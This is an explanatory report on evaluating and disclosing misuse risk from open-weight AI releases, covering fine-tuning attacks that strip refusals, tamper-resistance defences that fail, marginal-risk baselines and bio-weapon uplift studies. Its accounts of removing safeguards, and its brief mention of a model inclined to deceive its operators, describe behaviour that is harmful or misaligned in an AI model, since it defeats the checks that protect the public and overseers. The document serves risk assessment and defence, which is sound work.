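Fine-tuning helped much less in cybersecurity. The original model never refused the cyber tests, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early on a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in these general skills, so a small amount of extra training on security exercises made little difference.

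OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either domain, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add a little to the biological capability available from open models but would not advance it significantly. This judgment contributed to the decision to publish the weights. They also warned against looking only at what each release adds, because a series of small increases could eventually bring open models to High.

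The study is strong evidence about what a capable team could have done with gpt-oss in mid-2025, but Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why it may understate the model's potential. Their training sets were fairly small, their software for running the model as an agent was simple, and they didn't put back the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining. Tests at release also can't account for later improvements in training methods and agent software, which may let an attacker get more out of the same weights in a few years. A disclosure should therefore give the date of its tests.

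### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked outside reviewers SecureBio, Daniel Kang, a researcher, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to examine its method. METR later reported publicly that it had read an early draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from tests of o4-mini, another model that OpenAI had fine-tuned in the same way. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments after receiving the reviewers' advice.

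OpenAI wanted the review to produce recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the fine-tuning or the evaluations, and would take no more than 14 business days to carry out. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA. By METR's account, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests then in use, so ProtocolQA could decide whether a model counted as High. OpenAI made these changes, among others:

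- It corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated performance, and tested all the models again.
- It added the training data with deliberate errors in laboratory protocols.
- It reported results for a version with only the refusals removed, which helps readers separate refusal from lack of ability.
- It described the assumed attacker more clearly.
- It plotted how scores changed when the model had more attempts at a question.

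According to the model card, OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all the reviewers. METR notes that nine of those 11 were its own, though its table lists only eight as implemented and one as partly addressed. OpenAI declined other recommendations, such as rerunning every evaluation with software that generates several attempts and picks the best, because it expected little gain.

OpenAI only partly addressed the most important recommendation, METR's request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, including which expert baselines it would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure for setting them. On the tacit knowledge test, every model that OpenAI tested beat the 63% baseline, the 80th percentile of individual experts, but none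 beat the 80% baseline, which represents the experts' most common answers. Without knowing the threshold, readers can't tell whether gpt-oss fell well short of High or only just missed it.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says this did not alter its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed from its discussion of the thresholds a reference to differences between the draft and the published study. The review is good evidence that OpenAI improved its test, but METR couldn't confirm the judgment that the model was below High because it never saw the standard behind that judgment.

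### Which attacker to simulate

Each of the four kinds of attacker that Tse and colleagues distinguish calls for a different test.

| Attacker | What they can do | Test that represents them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary user | Run the model with existing software and use published tricks to get past refusals | Harmful requests to the released model and to a copy without refusals |
| Skilled developer | Alter the model on a single machine with public tools | Removal of refusals on a small budget |
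| Professional team | Retrain the whole model and build agent software around it | Removal of refusals, specialist training and tools |
| Well-resourced actor | Draw on expertise, private data and computing power comparable to a developer's | The same, with the publisher's best data and methods |

A test that simulates a weak attacker gives a lower score, which understates the risk even from ordinary users, because they can download copies that others have altered. To decide whether to release a model, the publisher should simulate the strongest attacker who could plausibly want it. OpenAI chose to simulate an attacker between a professional team and a well-resourced actor.

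Results for cheaper attacks are still worth reporting. If a skilled developer can get nearly the same score as a team with a budget of millions, many more people could create the dangerous version. Defenders can concentrate on fewer groups if only the expensive attack works, at least until one of those groups shares its modified model.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the harm domain, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The same person may not have both fine-tuning skills and laboratory experience, so a publisher should describe both the person who alters the model and the person who uses it. OpenAI's biology test makes sense if these are different people, since its threshold concerns help for novices but the fine-tuning requires experts.

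Zhang also argues that, before testing, developers should specify which attacker they will simulate, much as medical researchers register their analysis of a trial before seeing its data. Otherwise a developer who gets a worrying result could dismiss the simulated attacker as unrealistic.

### Budget, alterations and when to stop

A small budget for computing or data makes the model look safer than it is. Data may be harder to get right than computing. Wallace and colleagues had to build sets of specialist questions and had no examples of previously unknown software flaws to train on. A publisher can also overstate the risk if it uses expert data that no outsider could collect. Some overstatement is reasonable when the release is irreversible, provided the disclosure mentions it.

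Nobody knows how much the need for data slows real attackers down. Each step of fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights once in response to a batch of examples. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The number of steps alone is therefore a poor measure of an attacker's effort, and a publisher should also report the money, computing time and staff time its test required.

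The publisher also has to choose which alterations to test. Besides fine-tuning, people can edit weights directly, change a model's internal signals while it runs, compress it or merge it with another model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that models with defences against fine-tuning remained vulnerable to simpler methods that involve no training. A publisher who tested only fine-tuning could therefore wrongly conclude that such a model was robust.

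Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison here in *TamperBench*, testing 21 open-weight models, mostly of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, against nine kinds of tampering. For each model and kind of tampering, they tried 40 settings and scored the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1. They kept the highest-scoring setting that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10% of its original value. Every model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under at least one kind of tampering. Smaller trials on models of 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results.

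The limit on how much ability a model may lose affects the result. When Hossain and colleagues dropped it, one Qwen model looked very harmful, but its general knowledge score had fallen from 59% to 18%. Such a model might agree to every request but give little practical help. Dombrowski and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, even though multiple-choice accuracy held up. A method that needed no training left quality almost unchanged. A publisher who relied on fine-tuning alone could therefore underestimate how useful an altered model would be.

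Testers can always look for a stronger attack, so they need a rule for when to stop. One workable rule is to stop when the model reaches the danger threshold, because further testing can't make the release acceptable, or when more effort brings little improvement. OpenAI did something like the latter in its cybersecurity testing. It used a separate set of challenges to decide when to stop training, then tried other ways to raise the score, none of which added more than four percentage points. The separate set matters because a tester who keeps the best of many attempts is partly selecting for luck. For the same reason, final scores should come from questions that weren't used for training or for choosing settings.

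Even a careful test can miss an attack that works. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". OpenAI warns in its model card that its cyber scores probably understate what the model can do. A tampering test gives a much better estimate of the worst case than a refusal rate does, but a publisher shouldn't present the result as an upper limit.

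### Can training make a model resist tampering?

The worst case would be less alarming if safeguards could survive fine-tuning. Researchers have tried to make safeguards more durable through tamper-resistant training, which aims to make harmful changes slow to carry out or damaging to the model. Many tamper-resistance methods build on unlearning, which trains a model to lose its knowledge of a topic.

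Casper and colleagues report that adversarial fine-tuning consistently undoes leading safety tuning and unlearning methods within dozens of steps. Researchers often report that their new defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples or steps, but the best last only several hundred steps when other researchers test them. Small changes in the attack can defeat a defence that looked strong in its inventors' tests, so a publisher shouldn't rely on those tests alone.

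Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to three models and found that none withstood the full range of attacks while keeping the model useful. On two of the models, four of the defences left average harmfulness after malicious tampering within 0.04 of the undefended level. A published Llama model with a defence called TAR did better, reducing the worst-case score by 0.12, but it scored about 18% on general knowledge before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the undefended model.

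Some defences helped against a much weaker attack, with no more than 64 training steps and few harmful examples. With carefully chosen settings, a defence called Booster reduced the harmfulness score of one Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. On a Llama model, it reduced the score only from 0.56 to 0.41. Another defence, CRL, lowered average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. These defences may therefore be worth using to protect deployers from accidental damage, even though a determined attacker can defeat them.

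*DETER* (2026), published in November, describes a method that suppresses learning about a hazardous domain during pretraining instead of trying to remove the knowledge afterwards. This made the knowledge substantially harder to regain through fine-tuning than either unlearning or filtering the training data alone, with limited damage to other abilities. The trade-off also improved as models grew. This is the most promising recent result, but earlier defences also looked good at this stage. Until outside researchers have attacked the method, a publisher who uses it should still report a full tampering test.

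Other recent papers explain why a low score on a hazardous topic isn't enough. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026), which aims to make released weights resist future learning, notes that a low score just after unlearning may reflect suppressed knowledge that later training can bring back. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs a mathematical example in which a model never saw the hazardous data but still acquires the capability in a single step of fine-tuning. It also shows that models containing the same amount of information can relearn at different speeds. These examples don't show that real models recover this quickly, but they rule out a general guarantee based only on what a model knows at release, so a publisher has to measure how fast the capability returns.

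*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) describes an unlearning method that also fails to resist full fine-tuning, but reports that reapplying the same change to the weights afterwards restores much of the effect. This could help a deployer who wants to keep the safeguard after adapting a model. It would not stop an attacker, who would leave out that last step.

### What to report at a minimum

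A publisher can disclose a tampering test without helping attackers. OpenAI described its training only in general terms and kept the altered weights private. The table lists the minimum information a reader needs, with gpt-oss as an example.

| What to report | What OpenAI reported for gpt-oss |
| --- | --- |
| Attacker assumed | A skilled team that can collect specialist data and retrain the model, but can't build an equal one from scratch |
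| Budget | A large computing budget, with a seven-figure sum in US dollars as an example |
| Alterations tried | Removal of refusals, further training in biology and cybersecurity, web browsing, a terminal and repeated attempts |
| Scores before and after | Both, beside o3 and, for biology, other open models and human experts, but without the threshold for High |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence intervals and reasons why the tests might understate capability |
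| What was not tried | Restoring the filtered training data, more elaborate agent software, and the same fine-tuning on competing models |

A disclosure should give separate scores for the released model, the model with only its refusals removed, and the model after specialist training. If most of the increase in scores comes from removing refusals, an attacker can produce it with little effort. If it comes from specialist training, the attacker also needs data and expertise.

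Confidence intervals show how much a score might vary by chance, but not how much a better attack might add to it. Tse and colleagues say that estimates of residual risk are less certain for open-weight models than for hosted models, and that developers should report them accordingly. They also recommend new tests after any material change to the model's training data, later training, tools or form of release.

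A small publisher can meet this minimum without OpenAI's budget. It can remove the refusals from a copy of the model, start with inexpensive tests in each domain, and state that it did not try specialist training.

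## Comparing the model with what is already available

A tampering test measures what an altered model can do, but not how much its release would change. Somebody planning an attack may already have a search engine, several downloadable models and a subscription to a hosted one. Marginal risk takes this into account:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the damage from each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all outcomes. Nobody can calculate this for something like a biological attack, so publishers compare test scores and infer harm from them. But the harm a model adds also depends on what people already have. It may be almost zero for a model with alarming scores if people can already download an equally good one, and large for a model with ordinary scores if it reaches people who had nothing comparable.

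### Six steps from a threat to its marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted a method from computer security to estimate marginal risk. It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal law.
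4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Estimate how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues tried the method on two threats. The first was automated searching for software flaws. Attackers had used tools to do this for years, and defenders could use them to find and fix flaws first. The researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models, and they judged the marginal risk low. The second threat was altered sexual images of real people, made without their consent. People could already make these with Photoshop, but a fine-tuned open model made it much easier for non-experts, and many image models could run on a phone or laptop. They found considerable marginal risk from this second threat and no easy defence.

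The sixth step turned out to matter for the first example. The low estimate from 2024 assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, and had written working exploits without human guidance. Defenders may still gain more than attackers from such models, but a publisher can't simply reuse the 2024 estimate.

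Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They concluded that these studies could not show an increase in risk on their own, not that the studies were wrong. An incomplete study can't show that the risk is low either. The method is a limited guide to release decisions because it doesn't weigh the benefits of openness and can't cover threats that nobody has thought of.

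### Search engines, open models or hosted models

The size of the marginal risk depends on what the publisher uses as its baseline. Comparing a model with search engines, textbooks and ordinary software shows what it adds to a world without such AI. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models gave people little more access to information for a biological attack than the internet did. *Public Safety*, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, similarly found no model available at the time, open or closed, that improved on online information for CBRN tasks, but it called the marginal risk of open models unclear. These conclusions concern models that are now more than two years old, so a publisher who uses this baseline has to repeat the comparison.

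The best existing open model is the most useful baseline for a release decision, because comparing a new model with it shows what the release would newly let people do without being monitored. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had for earlier releases, since OpenAI could do little after publishing the weights. The best open model in chemistry may not be the best in cybersecurity, so a publisher should choose a baseline for each domain. It should also give the new model and the baseline the same tools and remove the refusals from both, so that the scores reflect capability.

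An open model should be compared with what a malicious user could actually get from the best hosted model. The hosted model's full capability is a poor measure of this, because its provider can intervene. Using it as the baseline also usually makes an open release look harmless, because open models generally lag the closed frontier. But Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that hosted models are safe, since their safeguards can fail.

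Tse and colleagues would nevertheless decide how much testing an open model needs by comparing it with the most capable closed models. They recommend the most intensive evaluation for releases that exceed those models and simplified evaluation for releases well below them. This could lead to too little testing, because a model much less capable than the best closed models may still be the strongest one anyone can download.

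### Inkling: wide testing, few published numbers

Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's AI company, released its first open-weight model, Inkling, in July 2026. Inkling has 975 billion parameters and accepts text, images and audio. Before release, the company assessed in three ways whether publishing the weights would add material risk beyond that posed by existing open models.

Thinking Machines' internal tests covered CBRN and cyber capabilities, general misuse, and harmful requests in 17 languages. Four outside organisations also tested the model. Scale AI looked at general misuse, Handshake AI at vulnerable users and child safety, FAR.AI at CBRN and cyber capabilities, and Apollo Research at loss of control. Thinking Machines also fine-tuned a copy of the model to comply with harmful requests and repeated the CBRN and cyber tests. It found the copy comparable to existing open models and concluded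 that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

This assessment is broader than most open models receive. It covers child safety, includes outside testers and doesn't depend on the model's refusals. But Thinking Machines published no CBRN or cyber scores, did not name the models it used as baselines in those domains, and did not define "material". Readers can't tell whether Inkling fell far short of the best open model or almost matched it. They also have only the company's summary of the outside testers' findings.

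The safety scores in Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) come from two benchmarks of how models respond to harmful requests. Inkling scored 78.0% on the adversarial part of one, FORTRESS, compared with 36.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 96.0% for Claude Fable 5. These scores help someone choosing a model for a chatbot, but refusal tests provide little information about marginal risk.

Thinking Machines' fine-tuning study also seems to have been narrower than OpenAI's. The company describes training Inkling to comply but doesn't mention additional training in biology or hacking, so the result is weaker evidence of what a well-equipped team could do with the model.

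The card's explicit statement of residual risk is shorter still. It says that Inkling sometimes complies with role-play or indirectly worded prompts about harmful topics, and recommends adding a guard model. That describes only the model as released. The day after the release, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *Inkling* that the card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies. A table comparing Inkling's CBRN and cyber scores with those of named open models would have made the company's conclusion much easier to check, without giving attackers any instructions.

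### Muse Glimmer: scores for one domain, inference for two

Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for personal computers, in August 2026. Its model card, on Hugging Face's *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF* page, rates the model "moderate or lower" for chemical and biological risk, cyber risk and loss of control. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, this rating means the model could not substantially contribute to any of the catastrophic scenarios Meta has identified. Muse Glimmer wasn't capable enough for the framework to require an assessment, but Meta did one as a precaution.

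For chemical and biological risk, Meta published these scores:

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma4-31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Kimi K3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 41.5% | 50.6% | 45.9% | 58.9% |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 52.3% | 54.0% | 48.7% | 59.6% |
| Virology (VCT) | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% |
| Biology, multiple choice (WMDP) | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 89.1% |
| Chemistry, multiple choice (WMDP) | 75.2% | 80.5% | 74.8% | 84.2% |
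| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% |

Kimi K3, a larger open model, did better than Muse Glimmer on every test. Among the three models of similar size, Muse Glimmer led on multiple-choice biology and laboratory protocols but trailed Gemma on the other four tests. Meta concluded that the release was unlikely to enable new threats. Unlike the Inkling assessment, the Muse Glimmer assessment lets readers check the comparison and repeat it when another model comes out.

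The card gives no margins of error for these scores and reports no worst-case fine-tuning, and the table includes only one chemistry test. Meta also tested the obstacles that real attackers face. Those tests are probably a better measure of the actual risk, but the card gives only the resulting rating.

Meta published no cyber or loss-of-control scores for Muse Glimmer. It inferred its ratings for both risks from Muse Spark 1.0, a broadly stronger model that had received the same ratings. This is a reasonable first estimate, since Meta made Muse Glimmer by distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. But a model that is weaker overall can be stronger at particular tasks. In Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), Inkling-Small scored 40 on a general index and the larger Inkling scored 41, but Inkling-Small did better on all four coding tests. Coding is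 close enough to hacking that Meta should have run at least an inexpensive cyber test.

Inferring one model's risk from another's works even less well for loss of control, which depends on how a model tends to behave as well as on what it can do. A less capable model could be more inclined to deceive its operators. The method of release also matters. Meta plans its evaluations around how it will deploy a model, and would update its risk report if a hosted model became an open one. A developer that applies one model's rating to another should therefore explain whether the rating was already based on public weights and altered copies.

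### When small increases add up

Comparing each release only with the previous ones can hide a large increase in risk. In an invented example, the best open model scores 40 out of 100 on a test of dangerous capability. Five publishers then release models in turn, each scoring 3 points above the previous best, which raises the best score to 55.

| Release | Score | Increase over the previous best open model | Increase over the original baseline |
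| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 43 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 46 | 3 | 6 |
| Third | 49 | 3 | 9 |
| Fourth | 52 | 3 | 12 |
| Fifth | 55 | 3 | 15 |

If all publishers regard an increase of less than 5 points as marginal, they release all five models, even though the total rises by 15 points. If a model becomes seriously dangerous at 50 points, the fourth release crosses that threshold without anyone having to justify it.

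The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Google and Meta, calls this "risk creep". Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) adds that irresponsible developers can shift the baseline for everyone. If a sixth publisher released a model scoring 60 without testing it, every later model at that level would appear to add no risk.

One remedy is a fixed, dated baseline. According to the Forum, in mid-2025 Anthropic used a 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model's risk before safeguards. In Meta's current framework, the baseline is what people could achieve with existing tools but without general-purpose AI. The Forum had described Meta's earlier approach as counting other frontier models among the existing tools. The new baseline doesn't rise when a competitor releases a stronger model. Meta compares Muse Glimmer with Kimi K3, but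 being weaker than Kimi K3 doesn't show that a model is safe by this standard, because Kimi K3 itself might not be.

Fixed baselines have drawbacks. The Forum notes that they could hold back careful developers while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Withholding a model also prevents little harm if people can download an equivalent one. But a publisher can use both baselines. Comparing the model with the best current open model shows what the release changes, and comparing it with a fixed baseline shows the total increase. Both comparisons can use the same test scores, as long as the test still separates strong models from weak ones. In Meta's table, all four models scored within 4.3 points of each other on multiple-choice biology, but their scores spanned 17.4 points on molecular biology.

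Another remedy is cumulative review, in which Tse and colleagues ask developers to check periodically whether the combined trend across releases should change their threshold for release. A regulator or industry body might do this better, because no single publisher is responsible for that trend. Either would need comparable scores from many publishers, which assessments like Inkling's don't provide.

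Publishers can also commit not to release weights above a fixed level of capability, whatever their competitors do. The company policies that the Frontier Model Forum surveyed in 2025 were more flexible. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all allowed for changes to their safety measures if other developers went ahead without equivalent ones. OpenAI would make such a change only if it could confirm that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announced it publicly and kept stronger safeguards than its competitors. Keeping stronger safeguards gives little protection once the weights are public. A publisher with a fixed threshold may lose business without stopping its competitors, but if publishers adjust their thresholds to match one another, the least careful one sets the standard for everyone.

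### Why it matters who can run the model

Marginal risk also depends on how many people can use a model. Expected harm from misuse is roughly the number of people who try, multiplied by each person's chance of success and the damage a success would cause. Capability tests mainly concern the chance of success and the damage. A model that is no better than existing tools can still increase the number of people who try. For example, skilled Photoshop users could already make altered sexual images, but open image models led more people to try.

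The models in this section have very different hardware requirements:

| Model | Memory needed for a compressed version | Typical hardware |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inkling | At least 600 GB | Four or eight data-centre chips |
| Inkling-Small | At least 180 GB | One or two data-centre chips |
| Muse Glimmer | About 17–20 GB | One consumer graphics card with 24 GB |

Compressing Muse Glimmer to fit on that card lowered its average score across 15 benchmarks by only 1%. Hugging Face counted 136,783 downloads of the compressed versions in a month, although one person can download a model several times.

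Accessibility also affects the choice of baseline. Somebody with a single consumer graphics card can't realistically run Kimi K3, so their existing alternatives are models like Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B. Muse Glimmer scored 4.4 points above the better of those two on laboratory protocols. A comparison with Kimi K3 alone would not have shown this modest lead.

Memory requirements don't stop anyone who can afford to rent hardware for larger models or use a service that hosts them. But Kapoor and colleagues point out that dedicated hosting services know which models their customers use and could help to monitor misuse. Nobody can do this when a model runs on a home computer. NTIA treats ease of distribution as a separate source of risk, because people can pass on altered models and instructions for exploiting them without the developer's knowledge.

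Thinking Machines acknowledges that matching existing capabilities isn't enough, and says it considered whether Inkling's accessibility could make harmful capability easier to use. Yet it reaches the same conclusion in almost identical words in the cards for Inkling and Inkling-Small, although the smaller model needs 70% less memory. The conclusion may be right for both. Thinking Machines lists DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open model of similar size to Inkling-Small, with the same score on the general index, but that index doesn't measure dangerous capability. A publisher should state the cheapest hardware that can run its model, how much ability the model loses when compressed to fit, and how it compares in each harm domain with the best open model that runs on the same hardware.

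## Reporting biological and chemical weapons risk

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* tries to predict how terrorists might first use AI in a major biological, chemical or cyber attack. Researchers have no such attack to study, so model publishers have to estimate the risk from tests, and their estimates depend heavily on the kind of test. A model can beat experts on written biology questions and still give a beginner little help in a laboratory. Publishers should therefore disclose what kind of evidence supports their risk rating.

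### From an intention to a weapon

Somebody who wants to attack with a biological or chemical weapon has to choose an agent, obtain materials and equipment, produce the agent, turn it into a usable form and release it, all without getting caught. Failure at any stage ends the attempt. If the stages were independent, the overall chance of success would be a product:

chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

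Each p is the chance of getting through one stage. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance at each of four stages and a 2% chance at a fifth. Advice that raised one of the 50% chances to 100% would double the attacker's overall chance of success, while advice that raised the 2% chance to 20% would multiply it by ten. Testers therefore concentrate on bottlenecks, the stages where most attempts would fail without help.

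Written advice can help someone plan, choose a method and work out why an experiment failed. It can't supply materials or equipment, and it is a poor substitute for tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people mostly gain by watching and doing. Its effect also depends on the user's expertise. A trained scientist may need one missing detail, while a beginner needs help at nearly every stage and may not notice a wrong answer.

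Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* distinguishes between attackers for this reason. Muse Spark is a large model that Meta launched in April 2026 as a hosted service. Meta assessed whether the model could help people of low or moderate skill obtain low- or medium-impact weapons, and whether it could help skilled groups produce known high-impact agents. Meta put off a full assessment of help with new biological agents until a future deployment calls for one. Readers need to know about such limits because a rating applies only to the attackers it covers.

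### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks four kinds of evidence by how directly they address the help a real attacker would get, starting with the weakest.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple-choice knowledge tests | Whether the model lacks basic knowledge of the field | Whether anyone could put the knowledge to use |
| Laboratory troubleshooting tests | Whether the model can diagnose practical problems described in writing | Whether a beginner would describe the problem correctly or manage the repair |
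| Expert red-teaming | Whether specialists find the model's answers to realistic dangerous requests accurate and useful | Whether someone without their expertise would succeed |
| Controlled uplift trials | How much better people do real laboratory work with the model than without it | Success with an actual weapon, or the effect of later models |

The most common multiple-choice test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which has 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Anyone can run it cheaply, but many of the biology questions can be guessed without knowing the subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of them right, compared with 25% for random guessing. They removed the biology questions that three language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868.

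WMDP also no longer separates strong models from each other. A version of Muse Spark without safety training scored 88.4% on the biology questions, and Meta's much smaller Muse Glimmer came within two points of it. Yet Meta considered Muse Spark high-risk before safeguards and Muse Glimmer "moderate or lower", so a high score mainly shows that the publisher needs a harder test.

Troubleshooting tests are harder and closer to laboratory practice. The Virology Capabilities Test covers problems that arise in virology experiments, and Muse Spark scored 49.7% on it, well above the expert baseline. But the person who wrote each question has already picked out the relevant facts, which a beginner in the lab may not be able to do. Muse Spark's 87.3% on ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to find errors in laboratory protocols, counts only the questions it attempted, so it isn't comparable with a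 score that counts skipped questions as wrong.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge its answers. Meta worked with outside experts to turn this into a repeatable test with 44 tasks that represent bottlenecks: 15 chemical, 16 biological and 13 in non-scientific work such as planning. Each task had its own marking scheme. Meta called an answer "possibly enabling" if it earned at least half the points on average and "likely enabling" if it earned at least 70%. The table shows how many tasks were rated at least "possibly enabling".

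| Tasks | Muse Spark without safety training | Strongest open-weight model tested | Second open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Biological | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Non-scientific | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 8 of 13 |

Meta did not name the open-weight models. A separate group of consultants reviewed some of the tasks and Muse Spark's answers, and agreed that the model could lower barriers for attackers if Meta added no safeguards.

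This is better evidence than a quiz because the tasks concern the harm itself, but it still depends on judgment. Meta reports that experts disagreed about the design of some tasks and about how good an answer must be to help in practice. They disagreed so much about which errors would ruin an attempt that Meta left those errors out of the scores. The strongest open-weight model graded all the answers, including its own. Because the models had no tools or internet access, their scores are probably too low.

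### A trial with 153 novices

A controlled trial measures what people accomplish, so there is no need to guess how much a good answer would help them. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the largest public trial of this kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

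The participants worked on their own in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to request. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that the companies normally apply. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

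The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

The secondary results were somewhat better for the AI group:

- 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. This just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059).
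- Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference.
- The AI group completed the cell task about six days sooner on average.
- When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.

After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers also combined the tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI help made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI help could therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

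The trial was too small to settle whether the models helped. When planning it, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. So few participants did that, by their calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. "No significant difference" accurately describes the main result, but it doesn't mean that the models gave no help.

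The trial does show that written tests overstated how much these models would help beginners. Hong and colleagues had chosen the models for their strong scores on laboratory benchmarks, but the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the DNA task, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because much of the skill is easier to learn by watching.

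A publisher releasing a model now can't use this result to show that its model is safe. The participants mostly used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the trial ended. Since the best open-weight models trail the closed frontier by less than a year, today's best open-weight models are probably stronger than most of the models in the trial. People have also had more practice with AI and can connect it to specialised biology tools. Nobody in the trial used a model with worst-case fine-tuning, and the results don't cover trained scientists. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

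The trial also left out obstacles that real attackers face. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA task and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into a complete project. Newer models may improve people's chances of completing the tasks without removing those obstacles. Only another trial can show how much has changed. A publisher that cites this one should give the date of the models next to the result.

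### Muse Spark: one model, two ratings

Meta's ratings of Muse Spark show why a residual risk rating should apply to a specific deployment of a model. Meta rated Muse Spark "high risk" without safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would contribute substantially to a catastrophic chemical or biological attack. With safeguards, Meta rated the service "moderate or lower" and launched it.

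The safeguards included training the model to refuse, measures to deter persistent misuse, and monitoring of users' behaviour over time. Meta AI, the product built on Muse Spark, refused 98.0% of the 501 hazardous biology prompts in the BioTIER test and 99.4% of prompts in Meta's own test on chemical weapons. Meta assumed that attackers had no access to the weights, so it did not test malicious fine-tuning. That assumption was reasonable for a hosted service, but the lower rating therefore doesn't apply to a downloadable copy.

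Meta's later reports explicitly tie the risk rating to how the model is deployed. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* gives the lower rating for a version of the model used as "a chat interface within Meta AI". In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) again could not rule out high chemical and biological risk before safeguards, and this time could not rule out high cyber risk either. Both ratings fell to "moderate or lower" once Meta took its safeguards into account.

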